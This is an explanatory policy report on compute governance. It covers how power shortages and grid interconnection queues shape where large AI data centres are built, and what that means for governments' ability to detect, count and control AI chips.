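# How electricity constraints shape where AI computing is built and whether it can be governed

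## What is compute governance, and why does it matter where the chips are?

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by monitoring or controlling the chips and data centres it needs. "Compute" is short for computing power. Governments already do this. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations, and it has revised the rules several times since. A year later President Biden ordered American companies to report their largest training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

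*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, makes the standard case for compute governance. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to call back, whereas a chip is a physical object that sits in one place, has an owner and needs electricity. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the computing behind them, needs so many chips that finding enough electricity has become a problem. If power shortages change where companies put their chips, they may also change what a government can see and control.

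### What happens inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The processors sit close together in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall, because they must exchange data constantly. One standard rack from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, holds 72 processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and the heat is released by large chillers or cooling towers outside the building, which are easy to see from above.

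The computers are used for training, in which a model learns patterns from a vast body of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier training run takes about 10^26 calculations and a chatbot's reply about 10^14, so one run takes as much computing as roughly a trillion replies. With around a billion people using ChatGPT alone, replies also take a lot of computing in total, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI computing already went to inference.

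For governance, the important difference between training a model and running it is how many chips must work on one job. A frontier training run occupies many thousands at once. A single copy of a finished model needs perhaps a few dozen, and anyone who obtains the model's files can run a copy elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on deployment alone would come too late for the worst risks, and that oversight must also cover training. However, Ostrovsky reports that the final training run used less than a quarter of research computing at each of three developers, including OpenAI, and that much of the rest went to experiments and abandoned models. A rule that covers only the final run misses most of the work that led up to it.

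### Megawatts, FLOP and H100-equivalents

Megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. One GW is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The sites in Epoch AI's database range from under 50 MW, enough for a city the size of Albany, New York, to more than 1,000 MW, enough for San Diego.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. H100-equivalents measure a site's capacity, or how fast it can perform those operations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the peak rate of the H100, an Nvidia chip, at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format common in frontier training. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has chips whose combined peak speed matches that of 10,000 H100s, but it may not contain any H100s.

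*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 MW, or one kilowatt each. This round number is a little low for actual H100s. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight of the chips, so 10,000 chips draw 12.75 MW before networking, storage or cooling. Epoch AI's method adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment and then, by default, 20 to 40 per cent for cooling and electrical losses at peak, which brings the whole facility to about 17 to 20 MW.

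A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is small by current standards, but it could complete 10^26 operations in about 195 days if its chips ran at 30 per cent of peak speed, a rate that Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate. Leading companies use far larger clusters partly to finish sooner.

The power needed for a given amount of computing also keeps falling, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for computing equipment, or 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.4 MW.

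Efficiency is rising faster in Omaha than across the industry as a whole, where Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40 per cent a year. The growth of the largest sites implies a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. Power therefore grows 2.3 times a year and computing capacity 3.3 times, which implies about 43 per cent more computing per watt each year. The largest sites use more power every year, even though a site of any fixed capacity needs less. An inspector who looks for large electricity users would have to lower the cut-off every year to catch the same amount of computing.

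### Four properties, and what each depends on

Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on four properties of AI computing: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. Changing where the chips are located would affect some of these properties more than others.

Detectability depends on large sites. Tens of thousands of chips need dozens of megawatts, industrial cooling, a building the size of several football fields and many permits. Even so, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing. The same chips would be much harder to detect if they were spread across many ordinary-looking buildings.

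Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. This is as true of one chip as of a hundred thousand, so control depends much more on who holds the chips, and which government can give that holder orders, than on the size of the site. Ownership is becoming more concentrated, which favours regulators. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Regulators would deal with the same five owners however many buildings housed those chips.

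Quantifiability depends on both the chips and the building that houses them. Chips have published specifications, and anyone with the sales records can count them. Outsiders without those records have to estimate the number from the building. Epoch AI counts the fans on the chillers in satellite images, estimates how much heat the chillers can remove, and uses that to infer the site's electricity use and then the number of chips. The method works only for large sites with visible cooling equipment.

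The last property, supply chain concentration, has nothing to do with sites. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that TSMC of Taiwan made most of the most advanced AI chips, that one Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines TSMC relied on, and that Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Nvidia's dominance has since weakened. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts its share of the AI chip market at about 70 per cent, as Google, Amazon and others design their own chips. But TSMC makes those rival chips too, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still describes AI chips as made almost entirely by a single company in Taiwan. Regulators have therefore lost some of the control they could exert through Nvidia, but very little of what they could exert through TSMC.

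Policymakers have relied on these properties without testing them much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware controls, describes current policy instruments as based on unproven assumptions about technical feasibility.

### Governing the site or governing the chip

Compute governance can focus on sites or on chips. Site-based governance monitors data centres through satellite images, inspections, electricity records and reports on large clusters. Biden's order was partly site-based, since its reporting rule for clusters covered only those inside a single data centre. Chip-based governance follows the hardware from the factory to its owner, as export controls and proposed chip registries do, or builds controls into the chip itself.

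Koopmanschap and Barten asked which of these measures would still work if the computing needed for a dangerous model fitted into ever smaller facilities. Tracking new chips would still work well because the authorities follow each chip, although a small number would be easier to steal in transit. Finding hidden sites gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They considered only technical feasibility, and the measures might fail sooner for legal, commercial or sovereignty reasons.

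Tracking new chips also does not locate the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of sites covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79 per cent.

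Location still matters to people who would rather govern chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verifying what chips are doing often requires knowing where they are. They add that strong controls on the chip itself might one day make its location unimportant.

Sastry and colleagues warn in a footnote on detectability that decentralised training, spread over many data centres or run on lower-quality chips, might undermine it. Later they add that a given level of performance takes less, cheaper and more decentralised computing each year, which makes it "somewhat less governable". They counter that as long as greater scale keeps improving models, the most capable ones will need more computing than before, and only a few companies will be able to afford it. This is reassuring if the danger comes from whichever model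 is the most capable at the time, since the giant sites remain the right place to look. But if the danger begins at some fixed level of capability, the sites needed to reach it get smaller every year.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that are both called "decentralised". In multi-site training, a single company trains a model across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, and a government can still order that company to stop. In the other arrangement, volunteers pool their chips over the internet with nobody in charge. No such network was fully leaderless when the paper was written, but a government would have no obvious way to shut down one that was.

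### How a data centre gets its power

Most large electricity users connect to the grid through a high-voltage line that runs to a substation near the site, where transformers lower the voltage for the buildings. Before connecting a new site, the utility must study whether its lines and power plants can carry the added load, and the project waits in an interconnection queue.

The alternative is to generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. Engineers call this power "behind the meter" because it comes from the customer's side of the utility's meter. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have turned to it because of delays in connecting to the grid, and that Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to get a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. Many sites combine on-site generation with grid power. Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's complex in Texas, was planned to start on its own gas plant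 and add a grid connection as it grew. Epoch AI expects almost every site with its own generation to connect to the grid at some point, so sites with behind-the-meter power will rarely stay off-grid, meaning without any grid connection.

Companies are largely free to build where power is available, because distance from users barely matters for most AI services. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words.

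### Four ways the chips could move

Scarce power could push AI computing off the grid, across many sites, abroad or out of sight. A company can make any one of these changes without the others, and each weakens a different part of governance, though people often call all four "dispersal".

When a data centre leaves the grid, no utility studies its connection or reads its meter, and no grid operator can order it to cut its electricity use. Its buildings are still as large and as hot, though, and gas turbines can make the site more conspicuous. The turbines need air-quality permits, which often become public documents. In Memphis, University of Tennessee researchers working for *TIME* magazine found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in neighbourhoods near xAI's Colossus 1 data centre after the company installed turbines there.

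Spreading chips over many sites undermines rules that apply to a single large cluster, and it makes each building less distinctive. But it doesn't change the number of chips or who owns them, so purchase records still show the total.

Moving AI computing abroad raises the question of whose law applies to it. Satellites can see a large data centre campus in Malaysia as easily as one in Texas, but American inspectors have no right to enter it. The host country may not control it either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that having a data centre within its borders does not guarantee a country control over it if a foreign company runs it.

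Hiding a data centre is the direct threat to site-based governance, and it doesn't require leaving the grid, splitting the data centre across sites or moving it abroad. A data centre inside an existing factory, for example, could be the hardest of all to find.

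## Where are the largest AI data centres, and how concentrated are they?

The largest known AI data centre in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, where the computing equipment can draw 1,246 MW. Its owner is SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX has bought. Epoch AI tracks 99 large sites worldwide, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 GW in total. The five largest, all in the United States, account for 28 per cent of that. With cooling and electrical losses included, the 99 sites could draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

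The table combines those current figures with opening dates from Epoch AI's record of single-site capacity. It also shows the five largest plans in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The current figure for Microsoft's Wisconsin site is from July, in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026). All figures are for computing equipment only.

| Site | Location | Chip owner | First chips running | Power now (MW) | Planned power, five largest plans (MW) |
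|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | October 2025 | 1,246 | 1,531 in 2027 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | June 2025 | 1,037 | 1,925 in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | September 2025 | 824 | – |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | October 2025 | 676 | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft | October 2025 | 636 | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | April 2026 | 369 | 2,263 in 2028 |
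| Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | Oracle | not yet | 0 | 1,750 in 2028 |
| Hyperion | Holly Ridge, Louisiana | Meta | not yet | 0 | 1,632 in 2028 |

The five largest operating sites all opened between June and October 2025. Their ranking depends on the date and on whether size is measured by power or computing capacity. In early November, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first by power, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By computing capacity, Abilene ranks second, with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 818,000, because New Carlisle's Amazon Trainium2 chips deliver less computing per watt than Abilene's Nvidia chips. About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that range is 890 to 1,740 MW, so New Carlisle could still be larger.

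Companies announce far more capacity than Epoch AI forecasts. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026), Meta expects Hyperion to become a 5 GW facility, about three times Epoch AI's figure for 2028. Both figures may be right, since Epoch AI includes only projects that are under construction and likely to be finished, and rarely looks more than two or three years ahead.

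### How Epoch AI builds its map

Epoch AI first learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It then looks for them in satellite images and local permit records.

Epoch AI drew on all of these sources for Stargate Abilene. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) begins the site's timeline with land clearing in May 2024. An air-quality permit application contained blueprints of the first two buildings, and the developer, Crusoe, published power and chip figures in an annual report. Epoch AI arrived at six estimates of the power each building needs, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW, of which 103 MW goes to computing equipment.

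Some of the dates come from Oracle, where an executive told investors in September 2026 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI had no such statement for the last two, so it compared images of the buildings. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had seven months before opening, which suggested that Building 8 would open in November. The timing of the last quarter of Abilene's 824 MW therefore depends on an assumption about the pace of construction.

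Such inferences are sometimes wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records two corrections from April 2026. Epoch AI pushed back its dates for Abilene after Oracle wrote that only 200 MW was running. It also removed six buildings from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus, based on information from an industry expert, which lowered the site's estimated final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Permits are often harder to find outside the United States, so mistakes there are probably harder to catch.

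### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, cite Epoch AI figures of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 15 per cent of them in identified facilities. That share is low mostly because Epoch AI had examined few sites, so it doesn't show that the other 85 per cent are hidden. The figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of some 15 million in the world. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, and by December it covered 99 sites and 46 per cent. The share rose because Epoch AI had studied more sites and companies had opened large new ones.

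The database also excludes some sites by design. American sites need roughly 100 MW of computing power at full size to qualify, though the threshold is lower abroad. Epoch AI also mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, so the database can miss older buildings that cloud companies have refilled with AI chips. If it covers the same share of power as of computing, the missing sites have about 18 GW between them, enough for some 370 sites of 50 MW. But the 46 per cent estimate is so uncertain that the missing power could be anywhere from 4 GW to 37 GW.

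Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were in operation. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the gap exists because sellers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million "chips" is close to Epoch AI's sales estimate, which suggests that it is also in H100-equivalents, in which case the number of physical chips is different.

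The ownership data leave less computing power unaccounted for than the map does. Epoch AI could not link about 4.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company, and it attributes 1.12 million of those to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Even 1 per cent of that remainder would fill three sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size below which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to become unreliable. The totals show no sign that anyone is hiding chips on a large scale, but they are much too coarse to rule out a few small hidden sites.

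### Concentration by owner, site, grid region and country

A few companies, most of them American, own most of the world's AI computing. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch AI's figures for four others: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. The five companies' combined share rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but Epoch AI has too little ownership data to extend the comparison back to the start of 2023.

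The companies that use AI data centres often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents Abilene from Oracle, and Anthropic rents New Carlisle from Amazon. A site can also change users without any visible sign. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, an older Memphis site belonging to SpaceXAI, which develops competing models. A regulator's list of chip owners would have shown the same owner before and after the deal.

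The largest AI data centres have grown rapidly, but each still holds a small part of the world's AI computing. The largest site in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest in December 2026 had 1,475,000. The five largest sites together have about 13 per cent of the world's AI computing, assuming that their share of computing on Epoch AI's map matches their share of power. A year earlier, the five largest had about 10 per cent of the computing then in operation. The share may not have risen, because uncertainty about the world total puts the current figure anywhere from 8 to 22 per cent. The map leaves out most older sites, so it can't be used to calculate the share for 2023.

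The count also depends on what qualifies as one site. Epoch AI generally groups buildings that share an owner or operator and lie within about 10 km of one another, whether or not a network connects them. The same chips would appear much less concentrated under a law that applied to each building separately.

No grid operator serves more than two of the five largest sites. New Carlisle and Prometheus are on the grid run by PJM, which covers all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states. Colossus 2 is in the territory of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, and Abilene is on the Texas grid. Fairwater Atlanta is in Georgia, which has no regional grid operator like PJM.

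Concentration appears to be shifting between grid regions more than it is falling. PJM has 39 per cent of the power at the five largest operating sites but only 21 per cent at the five largest planned ones. MISO, which runs from the upper Midwest to Louisiana, has none of the five operating sites but 43 per cent of the planned power, at Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion. These shares cover only a few giant sites, and Epoch AI publishes no totals by grid region for 2023 or now.

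AI computing is far more concentrated by country than data centres in general. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the clusters Epoch AI knew of, and China had 15 per cent. But McCarthy (2026), citing an industry review, reports that American sites used only about 40 per cent of the electricity consumed by the world's data centres that year. The American share of AI computing had grown in the preceding years, as large technology companies overtook the public supercomputing centres of Germany, Japan and France.

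It is less clear how the American share has changed since May 2025. It may have slipped a little, but the United States still has the largest sites and most of the largest planned ones. China is short of chips, and Huawei, its leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. All the reported AI sites in Europe combined appear smaller than New Carlisle, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how democracies could attract AI data centres. Capacity in other countries is growing quickly from a low base. One site in Johor, Malaysia, grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026.

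### From northern Virginia to Abilene and Memphis

Northern Virginia became the world's largest cluster of data centres long before the AI boom because of its dense fibre networks and the many companies already there. It still attracts AI chips, and Epoch AI's map shows seven sites in Virginia, as many as in Ohio, compared with fifteen in Texas. But none of the five largest operating sites or the five largest planned sites is in Virginia. STACK Infrastructure's NVA02, one of the Virginia sites, had 61,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026 and should reach 250,000 by 2028, about a sixth of what Colossus 2 has today. The map omits most older data centres, so it understates Virginia's total computing and is a better guide to where companies are putting their biggest new sites.

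A 200 MW substation had stood on the Abilene site since 2022, two years before builders cleared the land for OpenAI. After an expansion in 2024, it could supply the first two buildings. A second substation, of 1 GW, was still unfinished when the first building opened. In *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data-centre projects, puts the time from the first structural work to the opening announcement at twelve months, the shortest it has measured.

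xAI reused old industrial sites around Memphis. It put Colossus 1 in a disused appliance factory. By May 2025 that site was receiving 150 MW from the grid, according to Cleanview, and the company had asked for 150 MW more. For Colossus 2, xAI bought a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and installed its own turbines there. The site still had high-voltage lines to a nearby gas plant. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests xAI may have chosen the Mississippi side to get faster approval.

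Amazon, by contrast, built New Carlisle on farmland. TelcoNews reports that the local utility worked with the company to bring in high-voltage power, and that seven buildings were running within seven months of construction starting. A site therefore does not need an existing connection if a utility can provide a new one quickly.

These cases fit the view that companies now go where they can get power soonest. The Carnegie Endowment reaches a similar conclusion from a financial model of data-centre investment. In the model, the wait between choosing a site and having electricity for the chips, known as time to power, affects returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. But the model compares countries, and the cases here include only sites that companies chose, because companies seldom publish the ones they rejected. Large campuses also need a lot of land. New Carlisle covers 1,200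 acres, and Hyperion's plot is more than three times the size of Central Park. Cheap land would draw such projects away from a crowded hub even if the hub had spare power.

The move away from Virginia has created new clusters. Oracle and OpenAI are preparing a second site 20 km from Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects that it will have 1,400 MW of power. When OpenAI pulled out of an expansion beside the original complex, Microsoft took it over. The two Colossus sites in Memphis have a tenth of the total power of the sites on Epoch AI's map. In New Albany, Ohio, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have sites in the same business park.

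Some of the new places are also becoming harder to build in. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of OpenAI's seven American Stargate sites, has banned more data centres. Power in Abilene may no longer be quick to get. DC Hub's *Oracle/OpenAI Stargate Abilene Expansion +600MW*, an entry in a commercial database, estimates a wait of almost 60 months for power there.

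## How long are the queues for a grid connection, and how much of them is real?

American grid operators keep one queue for new power plants and another for large new users of electricity, and a company planning an AI data centre depends on both. The queue for users decides when its site can connect, and the queue for power plants affects how soon there will be enough electricity to supply it. The waits are long, but developers request connections for far more projects than they will build, so the headline totals are probably several times larger than what will be built.

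### From request to electricity

A power plant joins the queue when its developer files an interconnection request with the grid operator or, where there is none, the local utility. According to *Queued Up*, the annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), engineers then study how the plant would affect the surrounding network, which new lines or transformers it would need, and how much of their cost the developer should pay. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets the operating terms and divides the costs. The developer still has to build the plant, and it can withdraw at any stage.

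A withdrawal also affects the remaining projects. Engineers studied them on the assumption that the withdrawn plant would be built, so they may have to repeat the studies. The remaining developers may also have to split the cost of upgrades among fewer projects.

Large electricity users, or large loads, go through similar steps. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid in most of the state, counts any site with a peak demand above 75 MW as large. The developer submits studies through the local utility, and ERCOT reviews them. Even after the studies are approved, the site can't draw power until ERCOT separately approves energisation, when the utility switches on the connection. ERCOT then tracks the site's metered power use.

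ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, counts a project in its total long before any of this is complete. Its lowest category consists of projects whose developers have not yet supplied enough information for a review to begin.

### Few proposed power plants get built

At the end of 2025, power plants and batteries with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting to connect to the American grid, according to the American Public Power Association's account of figures Berkeley Lab released in July 2026. The country's existing plants had a total capacity of about 1,320 GW at the end of 2024. The queue peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023.

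Most of this capacity will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13 per cent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 per cent. The previous edition of the survey, which covered requests from 2000 to 2019, also found 13 per cent. The share is higher by number of projects, at 19 per cent, because small projects succeed more often. By capacity, the completion rate was 17 per cent for gas, 9 per cent for solar and 5 per cent for batteries. Texas had the highest rate of any region, at 22 per cent.

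Even a signed agreement is weak evidence that a plant will be built. About 536 GW of the capacity now waiting has a draft or signed agreement, but historically more than 40 per cent of projects have withdrawn after signing. Developers also need land, permits, equipment, finance and a buyer for the electricity, and any of these can fall through.

Plants that get built take a long time. In 2025 the median project needed well over three years to get from request to agreement, and more than five to start operating. Rand and colleagues put the median wait for plants completed in 2024 at 55 months, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. More than half of the plants in that 2024 sample were in Texas, which connects plants faster than most regions do, so the typical wait elsewhere was probably longer.

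Texas is faster partly because of a policy called "connect and manage". Most grid operators make a new plant wait for upgrades to the wider network, but ERCOT lets it connect without them and orders it to cut output when the lines are full. Since 2010, Texas projects have taken about 23 months on average to reach an agreement, while projects in other regions that asked for a similarly limited service took 35.

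The queue accounts for only part of the delay. For plants completed in 2024, the median time between signing the connection agreement and starting operation was 35 months. In California, where that stage has been slowest, the main causes were permits, contracts to sell the power and unfinished transmission lines, none of which faster grid studies would have resolved.

Data centres go up much faster than this. The first chips at Stargate Abilene were running about 16 months after builders began clearing the land. If someone had requested a grid connection for a new power plant the day clearing began, and the plant had taken the median time, it would open in late 2028 or later. A data centre on the grid therefore has to get its power from existing plants, or from plants that other developers proposed years earlier, unless it generates its own.

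### Why the power-plant queue is shrinking

Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of proposed capacity in 2025, according to Berkeley Lab. *2024 to 2025 queue changes*, a separate count by the lab's data partner Interconnection.fyi, puts the queue at 2,273 GW at the start of the year. Developers then added 481 GW, withdrew 733 GW and brought 50 GW into operation, which left 1,971 GW. That is almost 15 GW withdrawn for every gigawatt brought into operation. The totals differ a little, but both counts show that the queue shrank because developers withdrew projects, and very little because they finished them.

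Regulators wanted much of this. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most of the country's high-voltage grid, issued Order 2023 to clear out weak projects. Before the order, many operators studied requests one by one in order of arrival, which rewarded developers for claiming a place early. Operators must now study requests in groups and give priority to the projects that are most ready, and they face fines if their studies are late. Developers must put down larger deposits and show when they apply that they control 90 per cent of the land. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2026 (Simpser, Bell and Bagshaw 2026, *Energy Law*).

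Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) credits the order with exposing unviable projects sooner, so that developers withdraw them earlier. But Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* links the withdrawals, which were heaviest in the second half of 2025, partly to that year's federal tax law and partly to large groups of projects in the Midwest and the Plains that had reached deadlines for deciding whether to continue. The data don't show how much each cause contributed.

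Gas capacity in the queue rose by 86 per cent in 2025, to 253 GW, while solar, wind and batteries each fell by 16 to 19 per cent. Developers complete a larger share of proposed gas plants than of proposed solar farms or batteries, so the capacity likely to be built has probably fallen by less than the queue's total.

A queue can shrink while new plants still face long waits, as happened at PJM, the eastern grid operator. S&P Global (2026) found that PJM's queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026. PJM had stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 while it worked through its backlog, so for about four years projects could leave the queue but new ones could not get a study. When PJM began the first round under its new rules, 715 projects with more than 200 GW qualified. Someone who wanted to build a plant in 2023 faced a three-year wait before the studies even began.

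### Texas has requests for five times its record demand

The queue for large users in Texas has grown faster than physical infrastructure could. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the demand under study rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the eleven months to October 2025. Eighty of those projects were for more than 1 GW each, and most were intended to start up by the second quarter of 2028. In June 2026 the grid operator, ERCOT (2026), was tracking more than 438 GW. A month later its chief executive told state senators the figure was 474 GW, about 90 per cent of it for data centres (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). Governor Greg Abbott used the same number on August 3.

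Electricity demand in ERCOT reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, which EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) confirms from federal data. The requests total 5.2 times that peak. Data centres alone account for about 427 GW, which is 4.7 times the peak and about 21 times what the 99 large AI sites on Epoch AI's world map could draw together, including cooling.

Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* cautions against reading either the June or the August total as a forecast. ERCOT's recent demand forecasts, which are based on such requests, would require Texas to more than quadruple its energy production in six years. ERCOT itself says these forecasts are wrong because of the flood of data centres, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).

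Experts cited by Utility Dive, a trade publication, think a substantial part of the 474 GW may be speculative or duplicative. A speculative request comes from a developer who has no tenant and perhaps no finance, but hopes a place in the queue will attract both. A duplicate request comes from a company that wants one data centre but applies in several places to see which can supply it first. Both are sensible responses to a long wait, but they lengthen the queue for everyone else.

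ERCOT's records show how much demand remains at each stage, which makes it possible to discount the queue roughly. The presentation to the senators broke down a total of 498 GW, which was a few weeks newer and somewhat larger than the earlier total. The last two rows of the table come from ERCOT's operational overview for July 2026.

| Texas large loads, July 2026 | GW | Multiple of record peak |
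|---|---|---|
| All requests | 498 | 5.5 |
| Enough studies and data to enter the first group study | 205 | 2.2 |
| Of these, likely to keep the capacity already studied | 65 | 0.7 |
| Approved to energise | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| Observed in use | 4.4 | 0.05 |

More than half of the total, 274 GW, belonged to 315 projects with no qualifying study. Another 20 GW belonged to projects whose developers had not sent ERCOT a dynamic model, which simulates how a site's equipment would react to grid disturbances. A developer that intended to build soon would normally have both a study and a model, but some of these projects may just be at an early stage. The remaining 205 GW can still include duplicates, since a company could pay for studies at two sites and build on one.

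Another way to discount the queue is to apply the completion rates of power plants. If Texas data centres were completed as often as power plants are nationally, 13 per cent of the 474 GW would get built, or about 62 GW. At the higher rate for Texas power plants, 22 per cent, it would be about 104 GW. These figures are illustrations, because data centres, unlike power plants, can fail for lack of chips or tenants. Duplicate requests would also lower the rate, since a company that files three requests for one data centre will complete at most one of them.

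Even if only a tenth of the 205 GW is connected, Texas will have to serve another 20 GW. Its record peak rose by only 5.6 GW between August 2023 and July 2026. The large users that ERCOT has already approved to energise could also use about 5.1 GW more than they do now. Some are probably still installing equipment, and others may have asked for more than they need.

Utilities also expect a lot of real growth. Walton (2026) reports in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* that CenterPoint, which serves the Houston area, thought 14 GW of its customers' projects would be eligible for the first group study. It forecast 50 per cent growth in demand on its system by the end of 2029, largely because of data centres. CenterPoint gave these figures with its quarterly results, and a utility has reason to show investors a growing business, but its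 14 GW is only 7 per cent of the eligible total.

### Batch Zero and the federal orders

Texas is trying to identify serious projects by studying them together. Previously, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, studied each large load separately, and every new one could invalidate the studies of projects further along, forcing those studies to be redone. In June 2026 the state's utility commission approved a replacement, whose first round is called Batch Zero. ERCOT says it is the first American grid operator to allocate capacity to large users in batches.

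To take part, developers had to complete the required studies by July 10 and post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. ERCOT also planned to check a sample of projects for proof such as equipment orders, land agreements and contracts with the companies that would use the site.

ERCOT would then sort the projects into three groups. Those with enough completed studies would count as "base load" and keep the capacity those studies had given them. (The term usually means a grid's constant minimum demand.) Others would share whatever the network could still carry, and each might get all, part or none of what it had asked for. The rest would have to wait for the next batch, which opens for applications in summer 2027.

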